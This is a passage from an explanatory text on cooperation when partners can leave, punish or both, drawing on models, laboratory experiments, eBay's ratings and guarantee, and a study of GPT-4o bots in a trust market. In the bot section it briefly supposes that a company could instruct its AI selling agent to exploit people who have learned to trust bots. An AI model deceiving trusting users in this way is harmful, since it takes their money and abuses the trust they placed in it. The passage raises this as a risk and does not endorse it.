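Berker and Conitzer call players that cheat and move on "serial defectors". They note that no retaliation can be more effective than leaving, because a cheat facing anything worse would leave. Exit also prevents subtler forms of control. Kangas (2026) proves in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control* that a player can no longer hold the two sides' payoffs in a fixed relation by making up for one round in later ones, since the partner may leave before then.

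### An opening spell of defection

Cooperation becomes possible if new partnerships are worth less than old ones. Players can achieve this by defecting for the first few rounds with any new partner, then cooperating, and leaving anyone who deviates from this pattern. A cheat that leaves must then go through the rounds of defection again with its next partner. Graser and colleagues follow earlier work in calling these rounds a "trust-building phase", though they note that players build trust by staying, not by defecting. Berker and Conitzer call them a "hazing period".

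The version with one opening round is simple enough to work out by hand. The arithmetic below is an illustration made for this purpose, not a quotation from the paper. Players that follow the pattern earn nothing in the first round of a partnership and *b* − 1 in every later round. In the long run a share δ of all rounds are later ones, so these players average δ(*b* − 1) per round. A cheat waits out the first round, defects in the second if the pair lasts that long, and leaves. It earns δ*b* per partnership on average, over an average of 1 + δ rounds, which comes to δ*b*/(1 + δ) per round. Cheating therefore does not pay if

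δ(*b* − 1) ≥ δ*b*/(1 + δ), or δ ≥ 1/(*b* − 1).

With *b* = 3, one opening round is enough when δ is at least one half. The table gives average earnings per round on either side of that threshold. Where one opening round is too few, it also gives the earnings with two.

| δ | Opening rounds | Players that follow the pattern | Players that cheat and leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
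| 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The same condition follows from the yardstick for partner choice. A cheat that defects on a cooperator gains 1, the cost it saves. Its victim always notices, so *p* is 1. The cheat then has to go through an opening round that it would have avoided by staying, so it loses a round of cooperation worth 2. It loses this only if chance would have kept the pair together, which has probability δ, so the average loss is 2δ, or 1.6 when δ is 0.8 and 0.8 when δ is 0.4. Waiting longer before cheating changes neither the gain nor the loss.

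The general rule is in the discussion-paper version of the study, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024). An opening of *T* rounds is long enough if

*b* ≥ (1 − δ^(*T*+1))/(δ − δ^(*T*+1)).

A long enough opening exists whenever *b* is greater than 1/δ, so δ must exceed one third when *b* = 3. The limit is the same for players that cannot leave. The option to leave therefore doesn't narrow the conditions under which cooperation can last, but it does reduce what honest players earn. When δ is 0.4, they earn 0.32 per round instead of the 2 they would earn if they could trust each other at once. They lose earnings again whenever chance separates them from a good partner.

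Partners can make the opening less wasteful by starting with small deals. In an example from Berker and Conitzer, both players earn 4 a round if they defect, 5 from a small deal and 8 from a large one. A cheat earns 11 in a small deal and 14 in a large one. If partners defect once and then go straight to large deals, a cheat averages (4 + 14)/2 = 9, which is more than 8. If they make one small deal in between, a cheat averages 7.5 by cheating in the small deal and about 7.7 by waiting for the first large one. Following the plan then earns more than cheating, if players care almost as much about later rounds as about the present one.

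The least wasteful opening may also be unfair. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) describes a game in which cooperation is worth 99 a round to each partner and a cheat gains only 1 more. One poor opening round is enough to deter cheating, and the least wasteful such round gives 5 to one partner and 50 to the other.

A population may not find the shortest opening that works. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, studied players with fixed plans that start again whenever two partners' actions differ. With the payoffs from the tit-for-tat example (5, 3, 1 and 0), patient players need two opening defections. The team simulated 100,000 starting mixtures of seven-move plans, with more successful plans spreading over time. The plans that the most starting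 mixtures converged on had longer openings than necessary. A player that starts cooperating as early as possible does badly while many of its partners are still defecting, even though everyone would earn more if they all switched.

Russell and colleagues also let partnerships restart by accident, even when neither player had deviated. Accidents weaken the deterrent because a player that may have to repeat the opening anyway has less to lose by cheating. With these payoffs, cooperation can be stable only if the chance of an accidental restart in each round is below one half.

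### Cooperation with and without the option to leave

Graser and colleagues found in simulations that the option to leave increased cooperation, although the need for an opening spell suggests that it should reduce it. Each of 100 players followed a small program that chose its next move based on its partner's earlier moves. Programs that earned higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and occasional random changes produced new programs. In one set of simulations the programs could only cooperate or defect, and in the other they could also leave.

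Players cooperated at least as much with the option to leave as without it, for every combination of *b* and δ. Averaged over benefits from 1 to 6 and values of δ from 0.01 to 0.95, the relative increase in cooperation was 42 per cent. Graser and colleagues warn against attaching deeper meaning to that figure, because stopping at a benefit of 6 was somewhat arbitrary. The increase would have been larger if they had stopped at 5 and a bit smaller if they had gone on to 7. Even under the most favourable conditions with leaving, players cooperated on average only 78.5 per cent of the time.

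They cooperated more even though cooperation, once established, was not permanent. While everyone cooperates, a player that has lost the ability to punish earns as much as the rest, so its program can spread by chance. Once enough players no longer punish, defectors can take over. Universal defection eventually breaks down too, and the cycle starts again. The average level of cooperation depends on how long each phase lasts, and the option to leave affects both phases.

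### Sorting through leaving

Graser and colleagues explain the first effect by comparing two kinds of player, here called "retaliators" and "leavers". Both defect in the first round and cooperate from the second. If a partner defects after that, a retaliator stays and defects for the rest of the partnership, which is partner control, while a leaver ends the partnership, which is partner choice.

Suppose that one player who always defects and never leaves enters a population of retaliators, with *b* = 3 and δ = 0.8. It exploits each partner once and then earns nothing until chance separates them, so by the formulas in the discussion paper it averages 0.48 per round. Among leavers it averages 1.33, because each victim leaves and it can then exploit someone else. Both figures are below the 1.60 that the others earn, but retaliation lowers this defector's payoff much more than leaving does. Retaliation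 would have no such advantage against a cheat that left after every defection, which would earn 1.33 among retaliators too.

The comparison changes when defectors are common. If they make up half of the population, leavers spend about 74 per cent of their rounds with other leavers, and defectors spend the same share with other defectors. Retaliators remain with whoever they happen to meet, so they spend only half of their rounds with one another. The same formulas give these average earnings per round:

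| Response to a cheat | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | Cooperators' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliating | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Leaving | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Defectors still earn more among leavers than among retaliators. But leavers gain even more from this sorting, and evolution depends on the difference between leavers' and defectors' payoffs. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014) had already tried to separate the effect of leaving on cooperation from the effects of other factors that support it.

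When leavers, retaliators and defectors compete in one population, leavers do better than retaliators unless defectors make up more than (*b* − 1)/(*b* − δ) of the players looking for a partner, which is about 91 per cent in this example. Above that level, a leaver is so likely to meet another defector that it would do better to stay in its present partnership, but defectors are then already doing better than both leavers and retaliators. Graser and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of *b* and δ and for longer openings, so leaving is the better response whenever cooperation is spreading in such a population.

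Sorting also protects cooperation when some players have stopped punishing. If defectors arrive while leavers are still common, the leavers escape them, but players that never punish stay with them. Selection then removes some of these non-punishers along with the defectors, which makes the next invasion harder. This protection requires new types to arrive often enough that defectors appear before the non-punishers have replaced everyone else. Otherwise, defectors take over as easily as they would if the non-punishers had replaced retaliators instead of leavers.

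### Escape from universal defection

The option to leave also shortens the periods in which everyone defects. Without it, escape from such a period begins when players that would cooperate if their partner did so first become more common by chance. A player that cooperates first can then gain, but only if partnerships last long enough to make up for its initial loss.

The option to leave gives a population another way to escape constant defection. Among players that always defect, one that defects and then leaves earns nothing, like everyone else, so this strategy can also spread by chance. Suppose every player adopts it, and then a new type appears that defects in the first round, stays, and cooperates if its partner has stayed too. Players that defect and leave are gone before they can exploit the new type, but two players of the new type both stay and begin to cooperate.

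The new type risks nothing by this, so it has an advantage however short partnerships are, as long as some reach a second round. Staying is an honest signal here because only players of the new type stay. It might not remain honest, since a cheat could also stay for one round and then defect. Whether cooperation can last therefore still depends on the condition on the length of the opening.

In simulations with δ = 0.9, populations whose members could leave escaped universal defection faster on average than populations whose members could not, at various benefit values.

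### Messages, records and deposits

Players in this model never say anything; cheating means failing to help, and the victim always notices. Lies are often harder to catch. For *b* = 3 and δ = 0.8, if partners notice only a share *q* of defections, a cheat's expected loss with one opening round falls from 1.6 to 1.6*q*. That loss matches or exceeds the gain of 1 only if partners notice at least 62.5 per cent of defections. A second opening round lowers the requirement to about 35 per cent, but it also reduces honest players' earnings from 1.60 to 1.28 per round. If partners notice fewer than one defection in eight, no opening is long enough to deter cheating.

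Graser and colleagues left out reputation to isolate the effect of leaving. They expect that information about past conduct could make partner choice more effective. They assume that players carry out their moves without error and have exactly one partner at a time. Finding a new partner takes no time, which helps both cheats and their victims. Unlike reinforcement learning agents, the players do not learn from experience, so a habit spreads only when others copy it.

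Players in the model can punish a cheat only by defecting or leaving, not by imposing a fine, and they cannot ask a new partner for a deposit. An opening spell of defection and a deposit both make it less worthwhile to cheat and start again, but honest players never recover what they lose in the opening spell, whereas an honest seller can get its deposit back.

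## Experiments in which people can leave, punish or do both

Unlike the players in the model, people in laboratory experiments can often pay to reduce a partner's earnings. In 2016 Pat Barclay and Nichola Raihani compared this kind of punishment with partner choice in two-person prisoner's dilemmas. Whether defectors cooperated in the next round depended heavily on whether their partner had just cooperated. Punishment had no additional effect once the analysis controlled for this. Some players also punished a partner while ending the partnership, when they could no longer benefit from any improvement in the partner's behaviour. Raihani and Bshary (2019) draw on these results in *Punishment*, a review of the wider evidence.

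This counts against punishment as a way of reforming a partner, though it does not show that leaving works better. It also casts doubt on earlier experiments in which people contributed more to a group after being punished. Raihani and Bshary point out that in some of these experiments the analysis did not account for how much the rest of the group was contributing, so people may have been following the others.

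A heavier penalty does not seem to help much either. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), strong players, who could punish more severely, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with weak ones. Defectors were again most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated, and punishment had no additional effect. According to Raihani and Bshary, defectors were no more likely to reform after punishment by a strong partner than by a weak one. Under the yardstick, stronger punishment should work better, because the yardstick assumes that the target only compares gains and losses. People also resent punishment and retaliate. Most of the experiments in which punishment appeared to work had ruled out retaliation by reshuffling the groups or hiding who had punished whom. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma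 with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) notes that players who punish in two-player games often end up with less than those who don't.

The threat of punishment can raise cooperation even if it doesn't make free riders contribute. In a group experiment by Kirchkamp and Mill, described by Raihani and Bshary, there were more free riders under the threat, but total contributions were also higher. People who were willing to contribute as long as others did gave more, apparently because they expected the threat to make others contribute.

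The option to choose partners has had clearer benefits. In the experiments in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, groups of 24 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could propose or delete links to one another. Being able to change links raised cooperation and average earnings, even when players could do so only slowly. With standard payoffs, cooperators ended up together mostly by avoiding defectors, and much less by cutting ties with defectors they already had. In the model, players knew nothing about a new partner and could learn about them only by risking a loss.

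### Why people punish

Punishment rarely reforms its target, but Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) conclude in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* that people use it to bargain with a partner they mean to keep. In their two experiments, some partners defected in the first round and later offered trust. The odds of responding to that trust by cooperating were 11 to 13 times higher among people who had punished the defection than among people who had let it pass. Those who had punished a defector were as likely to cooperate with that partner as with one who had cooperated from the start.

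Some of Barclay and Raihani's players punished partners they were leaving, which bargaining cannot explain. Raihani and Bshary suggest that people also punish to compete. Punishing usually costs the punisher less than it costs the target, so it narrows the gap between them or puts the punisher ahead. Raihani and McAuliffe tested this in a game where one player could steal from another. The victim always lost the same amount, but the thief ended up poorer than the victim, equal, or richer. Victims punished mainly when the thief ended up richer.

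A punisher with this motive enforces honesty poorly, because it may spare a liar who is doing badly and penalise an honest partner who is doing well. People in these games do sometimes punish cooperators, but very rarely when punishing costs them as much as it costs the target, since it then cannot improve their relative position.

Laboratory experiments may also overstate how much people like to punish, because participants often have no other way to respond to offenders. Raihani and Bshary write that outside the laboratory, people often withhold help from offenders or avoid them instead.

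### Intentions and outcomes

Martin and Cushman tested whether people base decisions to punish and decisions to leave on the same judgement. In their game, one player, the Roller, divided $4 by choosing and rolling one of two dice. The selfish die had a two-thirds chance of giving the Roller all $4 and a one-third chance of an even split. The fair die had the opposite odds. The other player, the Responder, knew both which die the Roller had chosen and how it had landed, and so could distinguish a well-meant choice from a good result.

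In the partner control version, Responders could add up to $2 to the Roller's earnings or subtract up to $2, at no cost to themselves. In the partner choice version, they could keep the same Roller for a second round or switch to a new one. Each version had 31 Responders. With partner choice, 24 of them based their response on which die the Roller had picked and only eight on how it landed. With partner control, 14 responded to which die was picked and 14 to how it landed. The contrast became clearer when Martin and Cushman added the answers that Rollers gave when imagining themselves as Responders. The share who responded to how the die landed was then 28 per cent with partner choice and 48 per cent with partner control.

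Martin and Cushman explain the difference by the purpose of each response. Someone deciding whether to stay needs to predict how the partner will behave, and intentions are a better guide to that than luck. Punishment can teach a partner, including one who did harm without realising it. They acknowledge that this explanation fits their own game poorly, because a Roller who chose the fair die had already done the best thing possible and the two players would not meet again. They suggest that people apply a habit that is useful in everyday life to a game where it has no use.

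A buyer of storage rarely sees what the seller chose to do. It sees that a file loads slowly, which could be due to a lie, a mistake or a temporary fault. If the buyer leaves after every bad result, it will also leave honest sellers that were unlucky.

Surprisingly, Rollers picked the selfish die more often when they faced possible punishment (23 out of 28) than when their partner could leave (13 out of 27). The punishment was weak by design, because the experimenters carried out the Responder's decision only one time in twelve. The selfish die earned a Roller about 67 cents more on average, while the Responder's reaction to the choice of die could change the Roller's average earnings by at most $4 × 1/12, or 33 cents. But a Roller whose partner left lost no money. People may dislike rejection more than a small fine, or the prospect of a fine may have weakened their wish to be fair. The experiment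 cannot separate these explanations, and it is not a fair comparison of the two mechanisms.

In a pilot study, Martin and Cushman let the players in the control version meet for a second round. Responders hardly punished or rewarded at all, and said afterwards that they feared retaliation. In a continuing relationship, the punisher can benefit if the target reforms, but the target can also retaliate.

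### What the alternatives are like

Whether leaving a partner is worthwhile depends on who else is available, and people take this into account. *Costliness and Social Context Shape Punishment and Partner Rejection Decisions* (Szanton, Martin and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies in which 543 participants imagined a partner who did not make an extra effort, such as a lawyer who would not prepare cases in the evening. A hundred new lawyers were about to join the firm, of whom 85 worked the extra hours in one version and 15 in the other. Some participants could dock the partner's pay while staying with him. Others could end the partnership, which would lose him the same amount.

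Participants were more willing to leave or punish their partner when most of the newcomers worked harder than the partner did, though this affected leaving more than punishing. They were less willing to do either when the partner would lose more as a result. The yardstick treats the penalty as fixed, but a harsher penalty may deter less than expected if fewer people are willing to impose it. However, participants were responding to imagined cases of low effort, and people might be less reluctant to penalise a deliberate lie.

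The target's alternatives also matter. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022) reports a trust game played by 1,039 people in the United States and Japan. The first player, the "truster", receives 100 points and can send some of them to the second player, the "responder". The points sent are tripled, and the responder decides what share to return. The truster can then give up 10 points to take 30 from the responder, up to five times. Each participant played both roles against a program posing as a person. Half knew they could change partners after two rounds, and the other half knew they could not.

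All participants also filled in a questionnaire about how easily people around them can form new relationships. In both countries, those who thought others had many such opportunities returned more points and punished less. Participants noticed the rule about changing partners, but their behavior was related to their view of everyday life. This is a correlation, since the researchers could not assign these views to people. The points were also worth no real money.

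The same experiment gives better evidence about how punishment affects a target who can leave, because the program punished people at random. As truster, it always sent 70 points, which became 210. If the participant returned less than half, the program had a 50 per cent chance of taking away 60 points. Among participants who returned less than half and could change partners, 54 per cent of those the program had punished wanted a new partner, compared with 31 per cent of those it had not punished.

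Punishment increased the wish to leave most among people who had been almost perfectly fair. Those who returned 40 per cent left the truster with 114 points and themselves with 126, the closest to equality that the rules allowed. Of these, 73 per cent wanted to leave after being punished, compared with about 30 per cent of those who were not punished. Among people who returned less, which left the truster worse off than if they had not trusted, punishment had no significant effect on leaving. A truster who punished everyone who returned less than 50 per cent would therefore lose fair partners faster than cheats. Under partner control alone, a mistaken penalty only makes an honest partner poorer, but if partners can also leave, it may drive them away.

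### Paying to punish a lie

These experiments measure cooperation, effort or fairness, but not honesty, because nobody in them makes a statement that could be false. People seem to treat lying more harshly than other kinds of cheating, so the results may not apply to it. Economists have separated the effect of a lie from the effect of the loss that comes with it, using a game in which one player announces a move and both players then move at the same time. The player who received the announcement can afterwards pay to punish the other. Receivers punished an unfavourable move more than twice as often after a false announcement as after an honest one.

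Experimenters use sender–receiver games, in which one player knows something the other needs to know, to test whether that anger keeps people truthful. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds a prize. The sender sees which box it is and names one, and the receiver then opens a box. The receiver keeps the prize if it is there, and otherwise the sender does. If senders named the right box more than half the time, receivers would do best to believe them, and senders would do better to lie. If senders named the wrong box more than half the time, receivers would open the other one. In equilibrium, the message is true half the time and carries no information.

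People tell the truth more often than this kind of analysis predicts. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz found in *An Experimental Study of Truth-Telling in a Sender-Receiver Game* that the extra honesty came from the people who paid to punish liars. These people seem to care about truth for its own sake. In group contribution games, by contrast, Raihani and Bshary report that free riders have sometimes punished as much as cooperators. When senders can pay to stay silent, many do, and more truthful people are more likely to do so.

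Although punishing lies is linked to telling the truth, the option to punish has not reduced deception in most experiments of this kind. One likely reason is that punishing is voluntary and lowers the receiver's own payoff, so receivers are tempted to leave it to others (second-order free riding). In the storage example, lying stops being profitable only if more than 80 per cent of the buyers who catch a lie punish it.

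Much of the honesty in these games therefore comes from people who dislike lying, and a software agent has no such dislike unless its training or instructions give it one.

### Choosing between people and AI

In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied promises in a market where people could choose partners but not punish them. In each round, a "selector" had 10 points and met two candidates. The selector asked both the same question, read their replies, and either kept the points or gave them to one candidate. Points given to a candidate tripled to 30, and the candidate returned as many as it liked. The 975 participants played in groups of 15, some of which included bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

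In all-human groups, candidates returned 12.3 points on average, so trusting them was slightly profitable. About 60 per cent of their replies contained a promise about how much they would return, but they often broke these promises, especially in later rounds. Selectors believed the promises at first and gradually learned to discount them, until the returns they expected were close to those they received.

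The yardstick predicts that promises will be unreliable here. Selectors always learned what their chosen candidate had returned, so they were certain to detect a broken promise. But everyone was anonymous, and candidates had no individual record like an eBay seller's. A candidate who broke a promise therefore lost nothing and met the next selector on the same terms as before.

The bots returned far more than people did (19.1 points compared with 11.4 in mixed groups) and kept their promises more closely. Yet when selectors didn't know which candidates were bots, they chose bots 41 per cent of the time and people 45 per cent. The bots' replies were more than twice as long, and a selector who always picked the longer reply would have found a bot in 95 per cent of the rounds that offered one. Selectors missed this clue, blaming bots when people disappointed them and crediting people with the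 bots' generosity. As a result, they made good choices less often than selectors in groups without bots (57 per cent of rounds compared with 68), even though better partners were available.

In a second study of ten rounds, half of the groups saw an icon showing whether each candidate was a person or a bot. At first, this made selectors less likely to choose bots. In the first two rounds they chose people 53 per cent of the time and bots 36 per cent, although they did not expect bots to return less. In the last five rounds they chose bots 54 per cent of the time and people 39 per cent. They had learned from experience to believe the bots' promises, while still discounting those made by people.

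Competition moved partnerships away from the human candidates but did not deter them from keeping more for themselves. They returned less than before, and so earned about as much from fewer partnerships. Jiang and colleagues point out that selectors could judge people only as a group, since the icon showed only a candidate's type. A human candidate who returned more would have improved the reputation of all human candidates but paid for it alone, so the icon gave no individual a reason to keep a promise.

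The experimenters gave the bots no memory of earlier rounds, so the threat of losing partners did not make them reliable either. The bots had only the rules of the game and a short personality description, with no instruction to earn as much as possible. Five other leading models behaved much as GPT-4o did under the same instructions, but a company could instruct its selling agent differently. Selectors who had learned to trust anything with a bot icon would then be easy to exploit.

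A third study ran for 18 rounds. With icons, selectors again moved from people to bots, and this time the human candidates earned less in the second half. Without icons, selectors also came to choose bots more often than people. In the second half, they chose bots 50 per cent of the time and people 41 per cent. But as they turned away from human candidates, they increasingly kept their points instead of investing them in bots. The selectors who were worst at judging candidates' returns were the most likely to stop investing.

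## eBay: seller ratings and the buyer guarantee

Every seller on the online marketplace eBay has an individual record, unlike the candidates in Jiang and colleagues' market. After a sale, the buyer can rate the seller as positive, neutral or negative and add a short comment, and later buyers can see both. These ratings are a form of partner choice. eBay later added a guarantee that refunds buyers when goods don't arrive or don't match their description. The guarantee is a form of partner control because it takes money from the seller regardless of what other buyers do.

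Buyers on eBay usually pay before the seller ships anything, and they cannot inspect the goods first. A seller can write "near mint" in a listing just as easily when it is false as when it is true. If the description is false, the buyer will often find out when the parcel arrives, but by then the seller has the money.

### What a good record is worth

If buyers trust sellers with good records, they will offer those sellers higher prices. A good record then brings in extra income on every sale, and a seller who lies risks losing that income for a single gain. According to *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006), this requires the extra income to at least cover what it took to build the record, and a seller must lose more from a damaged record than they gain by cheating. Buyers must also treat newcomers somewhat worse than established sellers, to discourage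 cheaters from starting again under new names.

Ordinary sales data cannot easily show whether buyers pay more for a seller's good ratings. Experienced sellers also tend to write better listings and answer questions faster, which could raise their prices too. Resnick and colleagues therefore worked with John Swanson, an established dealer in old postcards who had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. Swanson put together 200 pairs of similar lots and offered one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names with no ratings. He gave buyers the same service under every name.

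In the 198 pairs that the team analysed, the dealer sold 63 per cent of the lots listed under his established name and 56 per cent of those listed under new names. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1 per cent more when he used the established name. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 per cent less to 19 per cent more. Some of the difference may have come from old customers who recognised the dealer's name. Bidders who had rated him before the experiment accounted for 24 per cent of the bidding on lots under his established name, but only 11 per cent on lots under the new names.

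At the median price of $14.99, the premium is $1.23 per lot. A dealer who sells 20 lots a week, for example, would earn almost $1,300 a year from it. If losing the name meant a year without the premium, even a 2 per cent chance of losing the name would outweigh the $15 or less that the dealer could gain by lying about one lot. But one complaint does not destroy a record of 2,000 positive ratings, so an occasional lie puts much less at risk than regular lying.

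In a second experiment, one or two complaints made no measurable difference even to sellers with short records. The researchers bought lots from three of the new names and complained in negative ratings that the goods were not as described or were in worse condition. The dealer then listed 35 more matched pairs. He sold 16 lots under the names without a complaint and 14 under the names with complaints, and there was no clear difference in prices either.

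The experiment had so few sales that it could have missed a moderate effect. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never opened the detailed ratings. At the time, eBay's listings showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, which barely differed between the paired names. Yet an early complaint predicted more complaints. In eBay data from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings received a neutral or negative rating for 0.7 per cent of sales if they had no earlier neutral or negative ratings, and for 2.5 per cent if they already had one. In 2003 eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings next to the score. An early version of a study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after that change.

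### Which claims a record can support

Sellers gain more by lying about more valuable goods, so a seller's record should make their claims believable only up to a certain value. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) examined this in 960,029 fixed-price eBay listings of Pokémon cards from June to December 2025. A card's value depends on its condition, which buyers cannot check from a listing. In 4 per cent of the listings, the seller had paid a grading company to certify the card. In another 33 per cent, the seller described the condition without certification, and the rest made no claim about quality.

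Their model explains when buyers can believe an uncertified claim. A good card is worth *V* and a bad one nothing. If a share π of cards are good, a card sold without any claim fetches π*V*. A seller who passes off a bad card as good receives *V* instead, but then loses φρ in future earnings, where ρ is the seller's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1 and φ is the loss at the top of that scale. Lying does not pay if

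*V* < φρ/(1 − π).

With Kido and Ohtsubo's baseline values (π = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), a seller with the best possible reputation is believable for cards worth up to about 0.71, and a seller with half that reputation for cards worth up to 0.36. Above these limits, some owners of bad cards lie, and buyers discount sellers' claims. For still more valuable cards, honest sellers do better to pay for certification, which a bad card cannot get.

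The listings fit this pattern. Sellers with better records relied more on their own descriptions, and sellers of more valuable cards relied more on certification. Sellers with better records also got higher prices for cards they had graded themselves, but not for certified cards. eBay has since added inspection for some expensive goods. Its report for 2020 describes a new service in which independent experts check every watch sold for $2,000 or more in the United States.

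These data support the idea that buyers treat a good record as security for a claim. They don't show whether the claims were true, because they include what sellers claimed and what buyers paid but not the cards' actual condition. The model also leaves out the refund guarantee and assumes that every false claim damages the seller's record. If only half of them do, the limits of 0.71 and 0.36 are halved.

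### Sellers on their way out

A good record deters a seller from lying only while the seller expects to keep using it. By the yardstick for partner choice, staying is worth nothing to a seller who has already decided to quit, so even certain detection would not deter that seller from lying. The seller could list a last batch of goods under false descriptions and sell them at the prices buyers offer because of the good record.

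Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual eBay sellers over time and found that they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average just before leaving. Sellers with lower reputations were also more likely to leave. Some may have deliberately treated buyers worse because they planned to leave, but ratings alone cannot distinguish them from sellers who fell ill or ran short of money, shipped late, collected complaints and then closed.

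In the same study, a typical seller's weekly sales were growing by 5 per cent before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8 per cent after it. That is a much stronger response than Resnick and colleagues found, though Cabral and Hortacsu did not assign the ratings at random, and a seller whose service is getting worse may lose customers anyway. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers may take less care after the first one because they have less of a reputation left to protect.

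### Ratings that buyers never leave

Writing a rating takes effort and benefits later buyers, so buyers may leave it to others, a problem known as second-order free riding. Even so, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels report in *Engineering cooperation* that about 70 per cent of eBay traders left feedback. They attribute this to reciprocity, since people answer good treatment with praise and bad treatment with a complaint.

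Reciprocity also discouraged buyers from complaining. For years, sellers could rate buyers too. If buyers and sellers had each rated 70 per cent of the time independently, both would have left a rating in 49 per cent of sales. The actual figure was 64 per cent, which suggests that many were responding to each other. A buyer who complained could therefore expect a complaint in return. Bolton and colleagues compare this with laboratory games in which people punish less when the target can retaliate.

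In *Engineering Trust* (2013), the same three economists tested remedies in laboratory markets. Changing how buyers and sellers exchange feedback made ratings more accurate, increased trust and made trade more efficient. For example, a site can hide both ratings until each side has submitted one, so that neither can retaliate.

eBay chose a simpler remedy in May 2008 and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that the quality of the marketplace improved. They attribute between 49 and 77 per cent of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or selling less, which is sorting, and the rest to individual sellers behaving better, which is deterrence. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) also found that buyers became more satisfied after the change, but they saw no increase in the rate at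 which sellers left. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a bad seller can lose most of its customers without closing its account. Still, they leave open how much of the gain came from sellers who reformed.

Many bad experiences go unreported even when buyers don't fear retaliation. Bolton and colleagues cite a 2015 study of eBay by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, which found that sellers' ratings were 99.3 per cent positive on average and that the median seller had 100 per cent. Buyers with mildly bad experiences are less likely to report them, perhaps because they give the seller the benefit of the doubt. Nosko and Tadelis also found that some disappointed buyers left eBay instead of rating the seller.

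Such an exit does not warn anyone. On the reef, other clients can watch an inspection end in conflict and then avoid that cleaner, but on eBay a buyer who never returns looks the same to other buyers as a satisfied one who left no rating. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales. One satisfies every buyer, and 70 of them leave a positive rating. The other disappoints 20 buyers, of whom one leaves a negative rating and 19 leave none, while 56 of the 80 satisfied buyers leave a positive rating. The second seller still has a score of 98 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the first. The exit also hurts honest sellers, who lose a possible customer, almost as much as it hurts the seller at fault.

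### What the guarantee adds

The guarantee gives buyers a personal reason to report a bad sale, because a successful claim gets their money back, whereas a negative rating mainly helps strangers. It also deters cheating by sellers who are about to quit, if eBay can still collect from them.

A refund alone may not deter lying. Suppose a seller has a scratched card worth $10 and sells it as near mint for $50, gaining $40 from the lie. If the buyer returns the card for a refund, the seller loses only postage and time. If only 60 per cent of deceived buyers claim a refund, the lie still earns $16 on average. Ratings or some further penalty must offset that $16, which is easier than offsetting the full $40. A deposit larger than the price could do so without ratings.

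*Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) estimates the effects of adding buyer protection to eBay, which already gave badges to sellers with good reputations. The study distinguishes deterrence, in which sellers raised their quality, from sorting, in which low-quality sellers left at a higher rate. Together, these changes raised total welfare, the combined gains of those in the market, by an estimated 2.9 per cent. Unlike the seller names in the experiment by Resnick and colleagues, the guarantee was not assigned at random, so the estimate depends on how well the analysis separates the guarantee's effects from those of other changes on the site.

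Buyers also paid a smaller premium for a badge once the guarantee protected them. A buyer who can get a refund has less reason to pay extra for a trusted seller. The guarantee therefore weakened one of the rewards that make partner choice work, but it also added a penalty. Since seller quality rose, the penalty seems to have had more effect than the smaller reward.

Unlike ratings, the guarantee requires someone to handle claims and decide disputes, and it lets a dishonest buyer demand a refund for goods that were exactly as described. If the false claim succeeds, the honest seller bears the loss. In October 2019, Ina Steiner reported on the trade site EcommerceBytes that eBay's British branch was updating its guarantee together with its policy on abusive buyers.

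Buyer protection can also attract dishonest sellers. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese site similar to eBay. In their model, protected buyers trust more readily, which can draw in dishonest sellers and encourage them to cheat more. Stronger buyer protection on the site went with less favourable ratings, which is consistent with the model. The opposite result on eBay suggests that the details of a guarantee matter. If the site refunds the buyer but cannot recover the money from the seller, a dishonest seller still keeps the payment.

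## Reinforcement learning agents with partner selection, punishment or both

People who trade on eBay already know that cheating a customer can have consequences. A reinforcement learning agent has to find this out by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that have earned more. In a common method called Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After receiving a reward *r* and reaching a new situation *s′*, it changes the estimate to

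*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ × (best estimate in *s′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where α sets how fast it learns and γ sets how much later rewards count. If an agent expected 2 from cooperating, the reward and later prospects come to 3, and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes acts at random so that it can discover when another action has become better. When many agents learn at once, each has to adapt to others that are still changing.

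These agents have nothing built in that discourages cheating, so they cooperate only if doing so increases their reward. Most of them exchange no messages, though, so the closest thing to a signal is the record of an agent's past moves, which other agents use to decide whether and how to deal with it.

### Choosing partners leads to retaliation

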